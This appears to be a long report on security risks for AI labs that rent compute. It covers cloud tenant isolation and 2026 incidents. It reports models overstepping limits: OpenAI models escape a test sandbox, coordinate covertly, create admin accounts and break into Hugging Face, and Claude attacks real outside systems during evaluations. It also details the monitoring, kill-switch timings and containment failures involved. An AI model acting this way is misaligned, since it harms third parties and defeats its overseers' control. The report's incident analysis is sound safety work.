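Providers also use much of the same software, so one flaw can put customers of many clouds at risk. The Nvidia Container Toolkit connects containers to Nvidia's chips, and many AI services at all the major cloud providers rely on it, according to *NVIDIAScape* by the cloud security company Wiz. Wiz found a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container take full control of the server it ran on. If several customers shared the server, the attacker could steal or change their data and models. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale.

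Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia in May 2025, and Nvidia published a fix in July. The corrected version, 1.17.8, prevents a container's settings from influencing the privileged program that sets the container up. Providers that couldn't upgrade immediately could turn off the affected feature. An attacker could exploit the flaw even if the server wasn't exposed to the internet, because they only had to be able to run a container on it, which is what these services sell.

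This was the second serious escape Wiz had found in the same toolkit in about a year. Wiz had also used similar flaws to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, which host other people's software. Wiz concludes that a provider should assume its containers will eventually fail and put at least one stronger barrier around them, such as a virtual machine.

The 2026 tests support that advice. Nanos and colleagues still found the flaw at multiple providers between nine months and a year after the fix. Their test program escaped from its container and gained administrator rights on the machine underneath. But that machine was a virtual machine, and the testers didn't try to break out of it. It would still have separated them from other tenants on the same physical server, even though the provider hadn't patched the toolkit.

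Part of the problem is that providers are slow to install fixes. Only a handful of the neoclouds tested automatically tracked new security notices. Most of the others updated their software on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often. An attacker can read a notice the day it comes out and then try the flaw at one provider after another.

### What a previous tenant can leave behind

Only one customer at a time uses a bare metal server, but other customers may have used it before. In 2019 the firmware security company Eclypsium tested servers from SoftLayer, IBM's bare metal service. SecurityWeek reported that Eclypsium found a customer could plant a backdoor in a server's management controller and use it against the next customer. Wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor, because the controller keeps its software in its own memory.

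The Register (2019) reported that IBM had started erasing the controller's logs and regenerating its passwords, and had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) argued that the problem wasn't limited to IBM and called firmware risk a fundamental gap in cloud security.

Seven years later, the small computer in a server's network card can cause a similar problem. By default, Nvidia's BlueField cards trust the server's administrator. That is reasonable in a company's own data centre, but the administrator of a rented bare metal server is usually the tenant. A hostile tenant could then tamper with the firewall meant to contain them, or install software on the card. Reinstalling the server does not reset the card, so the altered software could still be there for the next tenant.

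Nvidia provides a stricter mode that stops the server from managing its card. Nanos and colleagues looked for this problem at only a handful of providers and found at least one exposed server. Providers do make the mistake, then, but the sample is too small to show much about how common it is. Nanos and colleagues recommend reinstalling the card's software between tenants, along with everything else. In its guide, Nvidia tells operators to wipe the memory and local drives and to check that the firmware in every device is in a known good state.

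AWS stops tenants from rewriting firmware. It also designs its own cards and keeps them physically separate from the main board, where customers' software runs. The keys that encrypt storage and network traffic exist in readable form only in the cards' protected memory, which that software can't reach.

A lab that takes over a newly built cluster has no previous tenant to worry about at first, but when servers break, the replacements may have been used by other customers. The lab could ask its provider to use only new parts, or to prove that it has reinstalled the firmware on used ones. Proof is better than the provider's word alone, because an altered device may look normal to its users.

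### Are hyperscalers safer than neoclouds?

Hyperscalers don't consistently rank above neoclouds in SemiAnalysis's published results, although its report is titled *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*. Its September 2026 ratings put two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius, in the highest tier, Google and Oracle one tier below, and Azure two tiers below. The ratings cover ten categories, including reliability and support, so they don't show that CoreWeave separates its tenants better than Google does.

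The tests of software versions are more directly relevant, though very limited. SemiAnalysis found an Nvidia driver older than its minimum version in the Azure environments it tested. But Azure passed a separate set of four checks, all of which an unnamed, low-rated neocloud failed. Out-of-date software doesn't always expose one tenant to another, and a provider with several services may maintain some better than others.

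Hyperscalers do more to invite scrutiny than neoclouds do. Azure and Google pay outside researchers six-figure sums for the most serious flaws. Together is the only neocloud that Nanos and colleagues know of with a paid programme; the others at best publish an address for reports. AWS has published detailed accounts of its design, and AWS (2026) describes a newer component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, in terms of "mathematical proof of correctness" in conference slides. AWS also says in the slides that NCC Group's 2023 review affirmed all of Nitro's security claims. That description is too broad, because the review focused on whether AWS's own staff could reach customers' data. It is only indirect evidence about attacks by other tenants.

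The large clouds have also had isolation flaws. Wiz lists Azure, IBM and Alibaba Cloud among the companies in its earlier research on weak barriers between customers. But the large clouds have had many more years than the neoclouds to find and fix such flaws, and more staff to do it.

Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, was much harsher about neoclouds in November 2026. After evaluating several leading ones, he found only one that he would trust with customers' work, according to Prior (2026), in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*. Because Databricks uses Nebius, Prior suggests that it was the one he trusted. Wendell wrote that some "top" neoclouds lacked a basic understanding of tenant isolation. This is one executive's opinion, and he didn't name the companies or publish his tests.

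A typical neocloud is probably worse at separating tenants than a hyperscaler. The evidence is fairly consistent but mostly anecdotal, and it doesn't apply to the best neoclouds, which may separate tenants as well as a hyperscaler or better. Nobody has published failure counts from the same isolation tests run on both groups.

### What this means for a frontier lab

Most of the attacks in the SemiAnalysis tests need a server or a Kubernetes cluster that several tenants share. Frontier labs avoid both when they rent dedicated bare metal clusters. In the largest deals, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, AI companies sign multi-year contracts for single-tenant sites, the biggest with about 100,000 chips. A lab that is alone on a site also has no neighbours on the backend network. SemiAnalysis rates managed clusters, in which the provider sets up most of the software, and its testers used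 only a few servers at a time. Its results are therefore much better evidence about start-ups and ordinary companies renting chips than about OpenAI's or Anthropic's largest training runs.

The dashboard failure could most easily affect a dedicated cluster. A provider may collect measurements from all its sites in one system, which would include a lab that shares no hardware with anyone. Limiting the provider to read-only access wouldn't have prevented this failure, because the dashboard's credential needed only read access. The provider's administrator keys could be worse. On one test cluster, a single provider key gave full control of every server. A lab that refuses to give the provider that kind of access also protects itself from another tenant who steals the provider's keys.

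Labs do not run everything on their largest clusters. Claude also runs in the hyperscalers' general commercial clouds, where the provider must keep many tenants apart. A lab may also rent a few extra servers for an experiment, or buy a service from a smaller company that rents from a neocloud. The AI labs whose information turned up in the tests may have been exposed through an arrangement like these, although Nanos and colleagues don't say which labs they were or what they were running.

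Containers cause a related problem inside a lab's own cluster. If a lab uses them to confine code written by a model, code that escapes its container gains control of the server. Renting the whole machine keeps other customers off it but doesn't separate the model's code from the lab's other work there. To separate them, the lab needs to run the container inside a virtual machine or move the model's code to its own server.

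The barriers between tenants may also have to protect other customers from a lab's AI agents. After SemiAnalysis published its findings, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, warned that agents acting against their developers' wishes might try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. Such an agent could start inside a dedicated cluster, with whatever access the lab had given it. The provider's network cards, management systems and partitions would then have to keep it away from other customers' chips.

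## What happens when a model under test reaches systems outside its environment?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and entered other companies' systems without permission. The most serious intrusion was into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. By OpenAI's account, the models were looking for the answers to the test. They did not enter these systems to copy themselves.

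### Why labs test models in cloud sandboxes

OpenAI runs its sandboxes on virtual computers in the cloud, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The cloud suits this work because a lab can create thousands of machines and delete them afterwards. ExploitGym, the test the models were taking in July, has 898 tasks, and a lab may run each one many times.

Many tasks need software that isn't already installed, so OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory to run an internal package service that fetched software from the internet and passed it to the sandboxes. OpenAI thought this would be safer than letting every sandbox contact public websites directly.

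The package service weakened the isolation in two ways. It had its own internet access, so a flaw in it could give any sandbox a way out. It also served many sandboxes through one shared login, and models that OpenAI meant to keep apart used it to exchange information. Even if every sandbox is otherwise sealed and works as designed, a single flaw in such a service could connect them all to each other and to the internet.

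Cybersecurity tests also put more strain on a sandbox than most work does. Labs run them with some safeguards turned off to find out the most a model can do. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that models discussed with each other through the package service during the incident.

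### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's own disclosure give this sequence:

- Late May: a team inside OpenAI saw a model communicating through the package service, and cases of internet access that the rules didn't allow.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- 5 July: after the package service crashed, OpenAI opened a security incident and found that models had gained administrator control of the service. It took the service offline.
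- 7 July: OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. Models reached the internet again the next day.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent, which it had detected and contained itself.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests.
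- 20 July: OpenAI connected its own investigation with Hugging Face's and told the company.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced publicly that its models were responsible.

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first signs and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not realise that models had been communicating or understand why it mattered. They fixed the known faults in the package service and let the tests continue, which would be a normal response to broken software. But the models that had found those faults kept running and found another.

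Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner but knew much less about the cause. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published by Hugging Face, says the company didn't know which model was behind the attack. It had already reported the matter to law enforcement. The two companies linked their findings on 20 July, when some of the stolen credentials OpenAI had found matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. The address of OpenAI's package service had also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

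During the response, Hugging Face tried to use commercial frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. A company that depends on a hosted model for security work may therefore be unable to use it in an emergency.

Most of the detail about OpenAI's side comes from OpenAI, which had the security firm CrowdStrike check its key findings. OpenAI also gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to study the models' behaviour independently. Hugging Face published its first account before it knew who was responsible, and that account matches OpenAI's on the main points.

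OpenAI had put the models in a sandbox and tested it, but some outside experts thought the company had been careless. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Sanjay Beri, who runs the security company Netskope, asked why the models weren't in a proper sandbox. The decision on 27 June is harder to defend than the sandboxing, because by then the staff on call knew that models were using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network.

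### What each organisation controlled

The models passed through systems that belonged to several organisations:

| Organisation | What it controlled | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The models, their safeguards, the sandboxes, the package service and the monitoring | Models got out through the package service and later gained control of a research cluster |
| Hugging Face | Its platform, including the software that processes uploaded datasets | Models ran code on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories |
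| Modal, a cloud platform | The machines its customers use and the barriers between those customers | The barriers held |
| Modal's customer | Its own application and the rules on who could use it | Models used the application as a base for the attack on Hugging Face |

Modal's customer had set up an application that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in, which Modal says is never the default setting. The models stayed inside that customer's container, and no other customer's work was affected. OpenAI's technical report also finds that the models did not compromise the platform. The customer's identity isn't public. The application ran a version of CyberGym, an earlier test by the Berkeley researchers behind ExploitGym, but one of those researchers told Bloomberg that he didn't know who had put it there.

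Even if a cloud provider keeps its customers safe from each other, its machines can still be used to attack someone else. Modal advises customers to require a login and to restrict what their applications can contact. A provider could impose those limits itself, but that would make the platform less useful to customers who have a legitimate reason to contact many outside services.

OpenAI (2026) reported that models had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. JFrog wrote the software with the unknown flaws, and OpenAI chose to run it as the link between its sandboxes and the internet. Hugging Face had flaws in how it handled datasets, which it has since fixed. Legal liability is a separate question, but OpenAI had the most control over whether the incident happened, because it chose the test, reduced the safeguards and could have stopped the run in June.

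OpenAI's cloud provider was also involved, because the sandboxes ran on a managed Kubernetes service in a public cloud. On 19 July, models gained administrator rights over the Kubernetes cluster and obtained credentials for other parts of OpenAI's cloud account, having started from the package service, which OpenAI hosted itself. A provider's control plane generally accepts commands from anyone with valid administrator credentials, so it may be working correctly while a model misuses a customer's account. A server's operating system also had a recently published flaw, but whether the provider or the customer is responsible for patching it depends on the service. None of this is evidence that a layer run by Azure, AWS or any other provider failed.

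### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), all three involved test environments from Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs.

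Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither had noticed. Unlike OpenAI's models, Claude didn't have to break through a barrier. It entered the systems of three real organisations, and in the most serious case it reached a database with several hundred rows of one company's data. Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself out of the test environment.

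The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Before that review, it had generally relied on automated checks of a sample of transcripts after the tests. A hypothetical 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of the six. The earliest incidents had gone unnoticed since April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything either.

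OpenAI had a similar case. On 29 July, Irregular told it that a model had broken into a real website during a test meant to be offline, and OpenAI (2026) reported this a few days later. The test's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real internet domain, and Anthropic described a similar coincidence in one of its own incidents. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) adds Meta to the affected labs. Competing labs that rent from different clouds can therefore still share a weak point in a small supplier.

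Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the connection before the tests or watched the logs during them. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is sensible, since a lab that gives an outside tester a powerful model can refuse to start until someone has checked the network.

Anthropic came to judge Claude's part in the incidents more harshly. On 30 July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both. In a later assessment, it altered one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them. It concluded that the behaviour was misaligned but narrow, because the models kept trying to solve the exercise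 and never hid what they had done. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts the final count at four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a target was real, while a newer research model stopped when it recognised this. Anthropic warns against reading much into the difference, because there were few cases and they were not a controlled comparison. A lab can't rely on the model to notice that someone has left the network open.

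In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran a test with internet access deliberately turned on so that models could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI told the models which simulated networks they could attack, but gave no clear rules for using the internet. Models from two labs then took unauthorised actions on real outside services. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. Sealing the network would have prevented this, but made the test less realistic.

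### What the labs changed

On 20 July, OpenAI cut off all outgoing traffic from its research sandboxes. It then removed the package service from that environment and required every sandbox to run inside a small virtual machine. By 23 July it had locked away the weights of the model family mainly responsible. Six days later it found another checkpoint from the same family and shut that down too. So even in an emergency, a lab may not immediately know where all the copies of its models are.

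Besides stopping risky runs, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August, it said its largest planned run was still on hold. It also extended its automated monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning and actions, to all tests and reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, a considerable amount for a lab short of chips.

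OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That claim is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident. Still, no such monitor was running on these tests in July, so even a much worse one would have been an improvement.

After the first round of changes, another research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September, and a mechanism for stopping it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a lab should have to document its safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.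 A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is under control.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described stricter rules. OpenAI now runs frontier training without an internet connection, and a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes these measures. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its models with tools, according to *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026).

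The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, which may be long after the problem begins. Under OpenAI's August rules, the monitoring system was meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. If those limits still apply, a model could keep running for about an hour before anyone gives the order. The automatic stop should be much faster, but only if monitoring detects the connection.

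Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. In July, OpenAI's staff had to rebuild a whole cluster and remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Programs that a model has started on another company's machines may keep running after the model stops, and the lab needs that company's help to remove them.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models until new rules were in place. It built a system that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. A security programme that began in April had already set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, but Anthropic admits that the programme had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies.

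Testers who work with Anthropic's less restricted models must now agree to a set of practices. By default, they must run cybersecurity tests in a hardened sandbox that can contact only the model itself, and check the configuration before every test. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, and watch the model's actions as they happen. Anthropic wants them to tell a model that it must not use the internet, rather than that it has no access. That instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

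In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. The suspension avoids the problem that AISI had, but makes it harder for Anthropic to learn how its models behave with internet access, which many customers' agents will have.

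### Would owning the data centre have prevented this?

Owning the machines would probably not have been enough to prevent the July incident. OpenAI already controlled the package service that failed, and it would have needed a similar service on its own machines. The same software with the same internet connection would have had the same flaws. The alert on 27 June would have gone to OpenAI's own staff in either case.

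A lab's own data centre might have limited the damage at a later stage. On 19 July, models that had reached OpenAI's cloud credentials changed network settings in a way that may have exposed some internal systems to traffic from the internet. A public cloud lets customers do this with a software command because that is convenient for ordinary business. If the test machines have no physical connection to the internet, stolen credentials can't create one. But the lab would have to design its site that way, and its own data centre would have much the same weakness if it ran ordinary cloud software. A provider could also build a physically separate site for a lab that rents.

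The weakness at Hugging Face was in its own data-processing software, which would have been just as exposed in the company's own data center. Likewise, the application run by Modal's customer would have accepted code from strangers wherever it was hosted.

In the tests with Irregular, models reached outside systems because of how the network was configured, not because of who owned the building. Anthropic says the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. That separation protected Anthropic, but not the three organisations whose systems were reached through the open connection. Running the tests in-house would have avoided the misunderstanding between the two companies, but two teams within Anthropic could have made a similar mistake. When Anthropic checked its own sandboxes, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, although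 none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

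## What happens to a lab when its provider is hacked, goes down or withdraws?

Even a lab that secures its own systems well can be harmed if its provider is hacked, has an outage or stops supplying it. An outage is usually the easiest to recover from, because the machines come back online. Replacing a large provider that withdraws could take a year or more. If hackers steal the lab's model weights, the lab can't make them secret again.

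### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI is a hosting company, not a frontier lab. It runs AI models, mostly open ones, for more than 10,000 business customers. In October 2026, it had a problem similar to a lab's because some of the machines it used belonged to another provider.

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, where customers had stored keys and tokens for other systems. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the credentials, and nothing published so far connects this first breach to a cloud provider.

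The second breach did come through a cloud provider. On 23 October, hackers attacked a company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used that company to reach the machines and run their own program (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). An unnamed person cited by Claims Journal said tens of thousands of files were involved, some containing customers' data (*Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

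At first Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it said the first intruder had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models. It linked that breach to a criminal group motivated by money. Such groups often resell stolen access to AI models, and Google's investigators have seen them run up more than $100,000 of charges on a victim's account in a day.

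Three customers have traced incidents of their own to Fireworks. One was Uber, which had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to work in. Fireworks discovered on 6 October that its credentials were being misused. On 7 October, an attacker used valid Fireworks credentials to read drivers' licence data in Uber's environment, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Fireworks did not tell Uber about the misuse until 9 October, when Uber cut the connection.

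A breach at the hosting company Fireworks put users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at risk, apparently without anyone breaking into Anthropic. Cursor, which makes coding software, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents, and nobody had removed other credentials from those records. As a result, Cursor's marketplace distributed a tampered Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October.

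The third customer, the workplace software company Notion, published a timeline in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning, and the day after that it deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks. On 6 November, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might also have accessed real customer data. The files included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI from under 1% of its customers' workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no label showing who had written them.

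David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind all three incidents. Still, a lab might face a timeline like Notion's. Notion acted within hours of the first warning, but that warning came nine days after the second breach and nearly four weeks after Fireworks discovered the first breach. Deleting the data could not affect copies that the intruders already had, so an equally quick response would have come too late if the files had been a frontier model's weights.

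### The stolen Microsoft key

In the worst known breach of this kind at a hyperscaler, a hacking group linked to China obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. In May and June 2023, the group used it to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Microsoft uses these keys to sign tokens, digital passes that let someone into an account without entering the password again. Anyone who has the key can make passes for other people's accounts. This key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the group use it to get into government and company email too.

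The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in an April 2024 review that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". The key dated from 2016 and should no longer have worked. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage, so an attempt to keep the service running left it less secure. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed logs it had paid extra for. Neither Microsoft nor the Board could establish how the group got the key.

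Microsoft says it now keeps its signing keys in dedicated security hardware and replaces them automatically. By April 2025 it had also moved the service that signs consumer tokens into confidential virtual machines, and it now gives customers more logs at no extra charge. These measures address what went wrong in 2023, but they don't rule out other flaws in the same system. In 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found one that could have let an attacker impersonate an administrator at almost any organisation that uses Microsoft's login service. Microsoft fixed it within days of his report and found no sign that anyone had used it.

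There is no public evidence that the group used the 2023 signing key against an AI lab, although OpenAI was already an Azure customer. A lab cannot inspect or replace a provider's signing key. But if the lab keeps its encryption keys on its own server, and that server doesn't accept the provider's logins, an attacker can't decrypt a stored model with a forged login alone.

### A blank field at Google Cloud

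On 12 June 2025, much of Google Cloud failed around the world at once. In its incident report, Google traced the failure to a check it had added two weeks before the outage to the program that decides whether each request to its cloud is authorised and within the customer's limits. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with some blank fields entered the system, which copied it to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so the program crashed everywhere.

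Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and turned off the faulty check everywhere within about 40. Most regions then recovered quickly. In Google's large Iowa region, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the system they depended on, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. A few services had problems for more than seven hours, including Vertex AI, which runs AI models for Google's customers.

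OpenAI reported that day that single sign-on and some other login methods were failing, and attributed this to problems at outside internet providers. Its models ran mostly on Azure at the time, but some users could not reach them. Customers can therefore lose access to a lab's models for an afternoon even when the lab still has all its chips, and spare chips would not have helped in this case.

According to Google, virtual machines that were already running mostly stayed up. The failure affected requests to Google's systems, such as a command to start a new machine. A training run could probably survive that for a while, but it would be at risk once a server broke and the lab couldn't start a replacement.

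### What checkpoints and spare chips can recover

Labs already design training runs to survive frequent failures. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. After each one, the run could resume from its last checkpoint.

Saving a training run more often reduces the work lost when something breaks, but it also takes more time. A standard approximation for the best interval between saves is √(2*CM*), where *C* is how long each save holds up training and *M* is the average time between failures. In Meta's run, failures came every 185 minutes on average. If each save held up training for one minute, the best interval would be √(2 × 1 × 185), or about 19 minutes, and a failure would destroy about ten minutes of work on average.

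With checkpoints like these, a seven-hour outage delays a training run by a little over seven hours. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, the lab loses 700,000 chip-hours, which a refund from the provider wouldn't restore.

A checkpoint also has to be stored somewhere the lab can reach. If the only recent copy is at the site that failed, the lab can't use spare chips at another site to continue from where training stopped. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, might be 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could copy to another site in advance in about 19 minutes. But the lab would then have to protect the second copy too.

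Checkpoints don't protect the databases behind a product like ChatGPT, which hold accounts and conversations. On 26 December 2024, a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre caused most requests to ChatGPT and several other OpenAI services to fail. OpenAI had copies of its databases in other regions, but switching to them required manual work by the provider, which slowed the recovery. OpenAI said afterwards that it would build its own layer between its products and the provider's databases so that it could switch without waiting for the provider.

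Spare capacity for serving customers is expensive to keep. If a lab divides its customers evenly among three providers and wants to survive the loss of any one, the other two must be able to absorb its share, so the lab can use at most two-thirds of its chips at each provider in normal times. With four providers the limit rises to three-quarters, but few labs will leave a quarter of their chips idle during a shortage.

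Labs also have a reserve in the chips they use for research. By Kahn's figures, research was about four-fifths of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. In an emergency, Anthropic could stop experiments and use some of those chips to serve customers, as long as the chips are set up for that and the right copy of the model is nearby. This could work well for a day or a week, but after several months the lab would be falling behind on its next model.

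### Ninety days' notice

A lab gets more warning when a provider withdraws than when the power fails. In May 2026, SpaceX told investors that its agreements with Anthropic "may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the same termination right.

Under the terms in its October filing, Anthropic has more time than this suggests. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, noted that neither company can give notice before January 2027. The initial periods of their two agreements end in January and March. By Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the amended filing, Anthropic could therefore lose the capacity in early April at the earliest under one agreement, and at the end of May under the other. The two companies made further deals between May and October, which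 may explain why the terms look different.

Losing SpaceX would be a larger loss for Anthropic than SpaceX's share of its contracts suggests. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion on short-term compute. SpaceX earned $5.0 billion that quarter from a customer it did not name, which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic. If so, about half of this spending went to a supplier that will soon be able to leave with three months' notice. SpaceX probably provided a smaller share of the computing, since short-term compute costs more.

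Anthropic orders most compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so a replacement ordered on the day of the notice would arrive 9 to 15 months after Anthropic lost SpaceX's machines. Other capacity is already due to arrive. Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's expected payments for longer-term capacity at about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. At full delivery, the SpaceX agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Losing them could cancel out much of the growth in compute that Anthropic expects, even if all the other capacity arrived on time.

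SpaceX has a strong reason to keep supplying Anthropic, because the unnamed customer brought in 34.5% of its revenue that quarter. But SpaceX's May filing gave the training site for its own model, Grok 5, as Colossus II, one of the two sites where Anthropic rents capacity, so SpaceX may eventually want those chips back. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to be the one that leaves, since Anthropic plans to replace costly short-term compute as its own dedicated sites open. That seems the more likely outcome if those sites open on schedule. If they are late, SpaceX could ask for a higher price without giving notice of termination.

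Some suppliers may be forced to withdraw. Anthropic has warned investors that some providers depend on borrowed money, and that capacity it has contracted for could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if the money runs out. Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a neocloud, includes $34.9 billion that ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building. Another supplier, Nscale, has promised only its best efforts to find financing.

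A lab that leaves a provider also has to deal with the weights still stored there. If it encrypted them with a key the provider never had, it can make any leftover copies unreadable by destroying the key. Otherwise it has to trust the provider, which may also be a competitor, to erase them.

### Hosts that invest and compete

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply, invest in, compete with and buy from Anthropic. Anthropic listed the risks of this in its filing, as Forlini reported. The three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" when chips are scarce, and could learn enough about Anthropic's business and computing needs to inform their own strategy. Even without reading any weights, a host can see how many chips Anthropic has ordered, where they are and when it wants them, which might reveal the timing of a large training run.

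Owning part of Anthropic gives these hosts little formal control over it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that generally has no votes. A host's influence comes mostly from what it supplies. Its financial stake should make it less willing to harm the lab, but Amazon reportedly set off a government action in June 2026 that took Anthropic's best models off the market.

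### What did Amazon do in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It was a general-use version of Mythos, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic had restricted access to it. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

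Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms the order and the shutdown but does not mention Amazon. The company believed the government was acting on a report about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

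Amazon's part is known mainly from unnamed sources. The fullest account is *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call that had been arranged to discuss something else. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models.

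Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials that evening to share its report. Axios' sources also said at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Asked about its role, Amazon said "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it does not share details of such discussions.

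| Claim | Who supports it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
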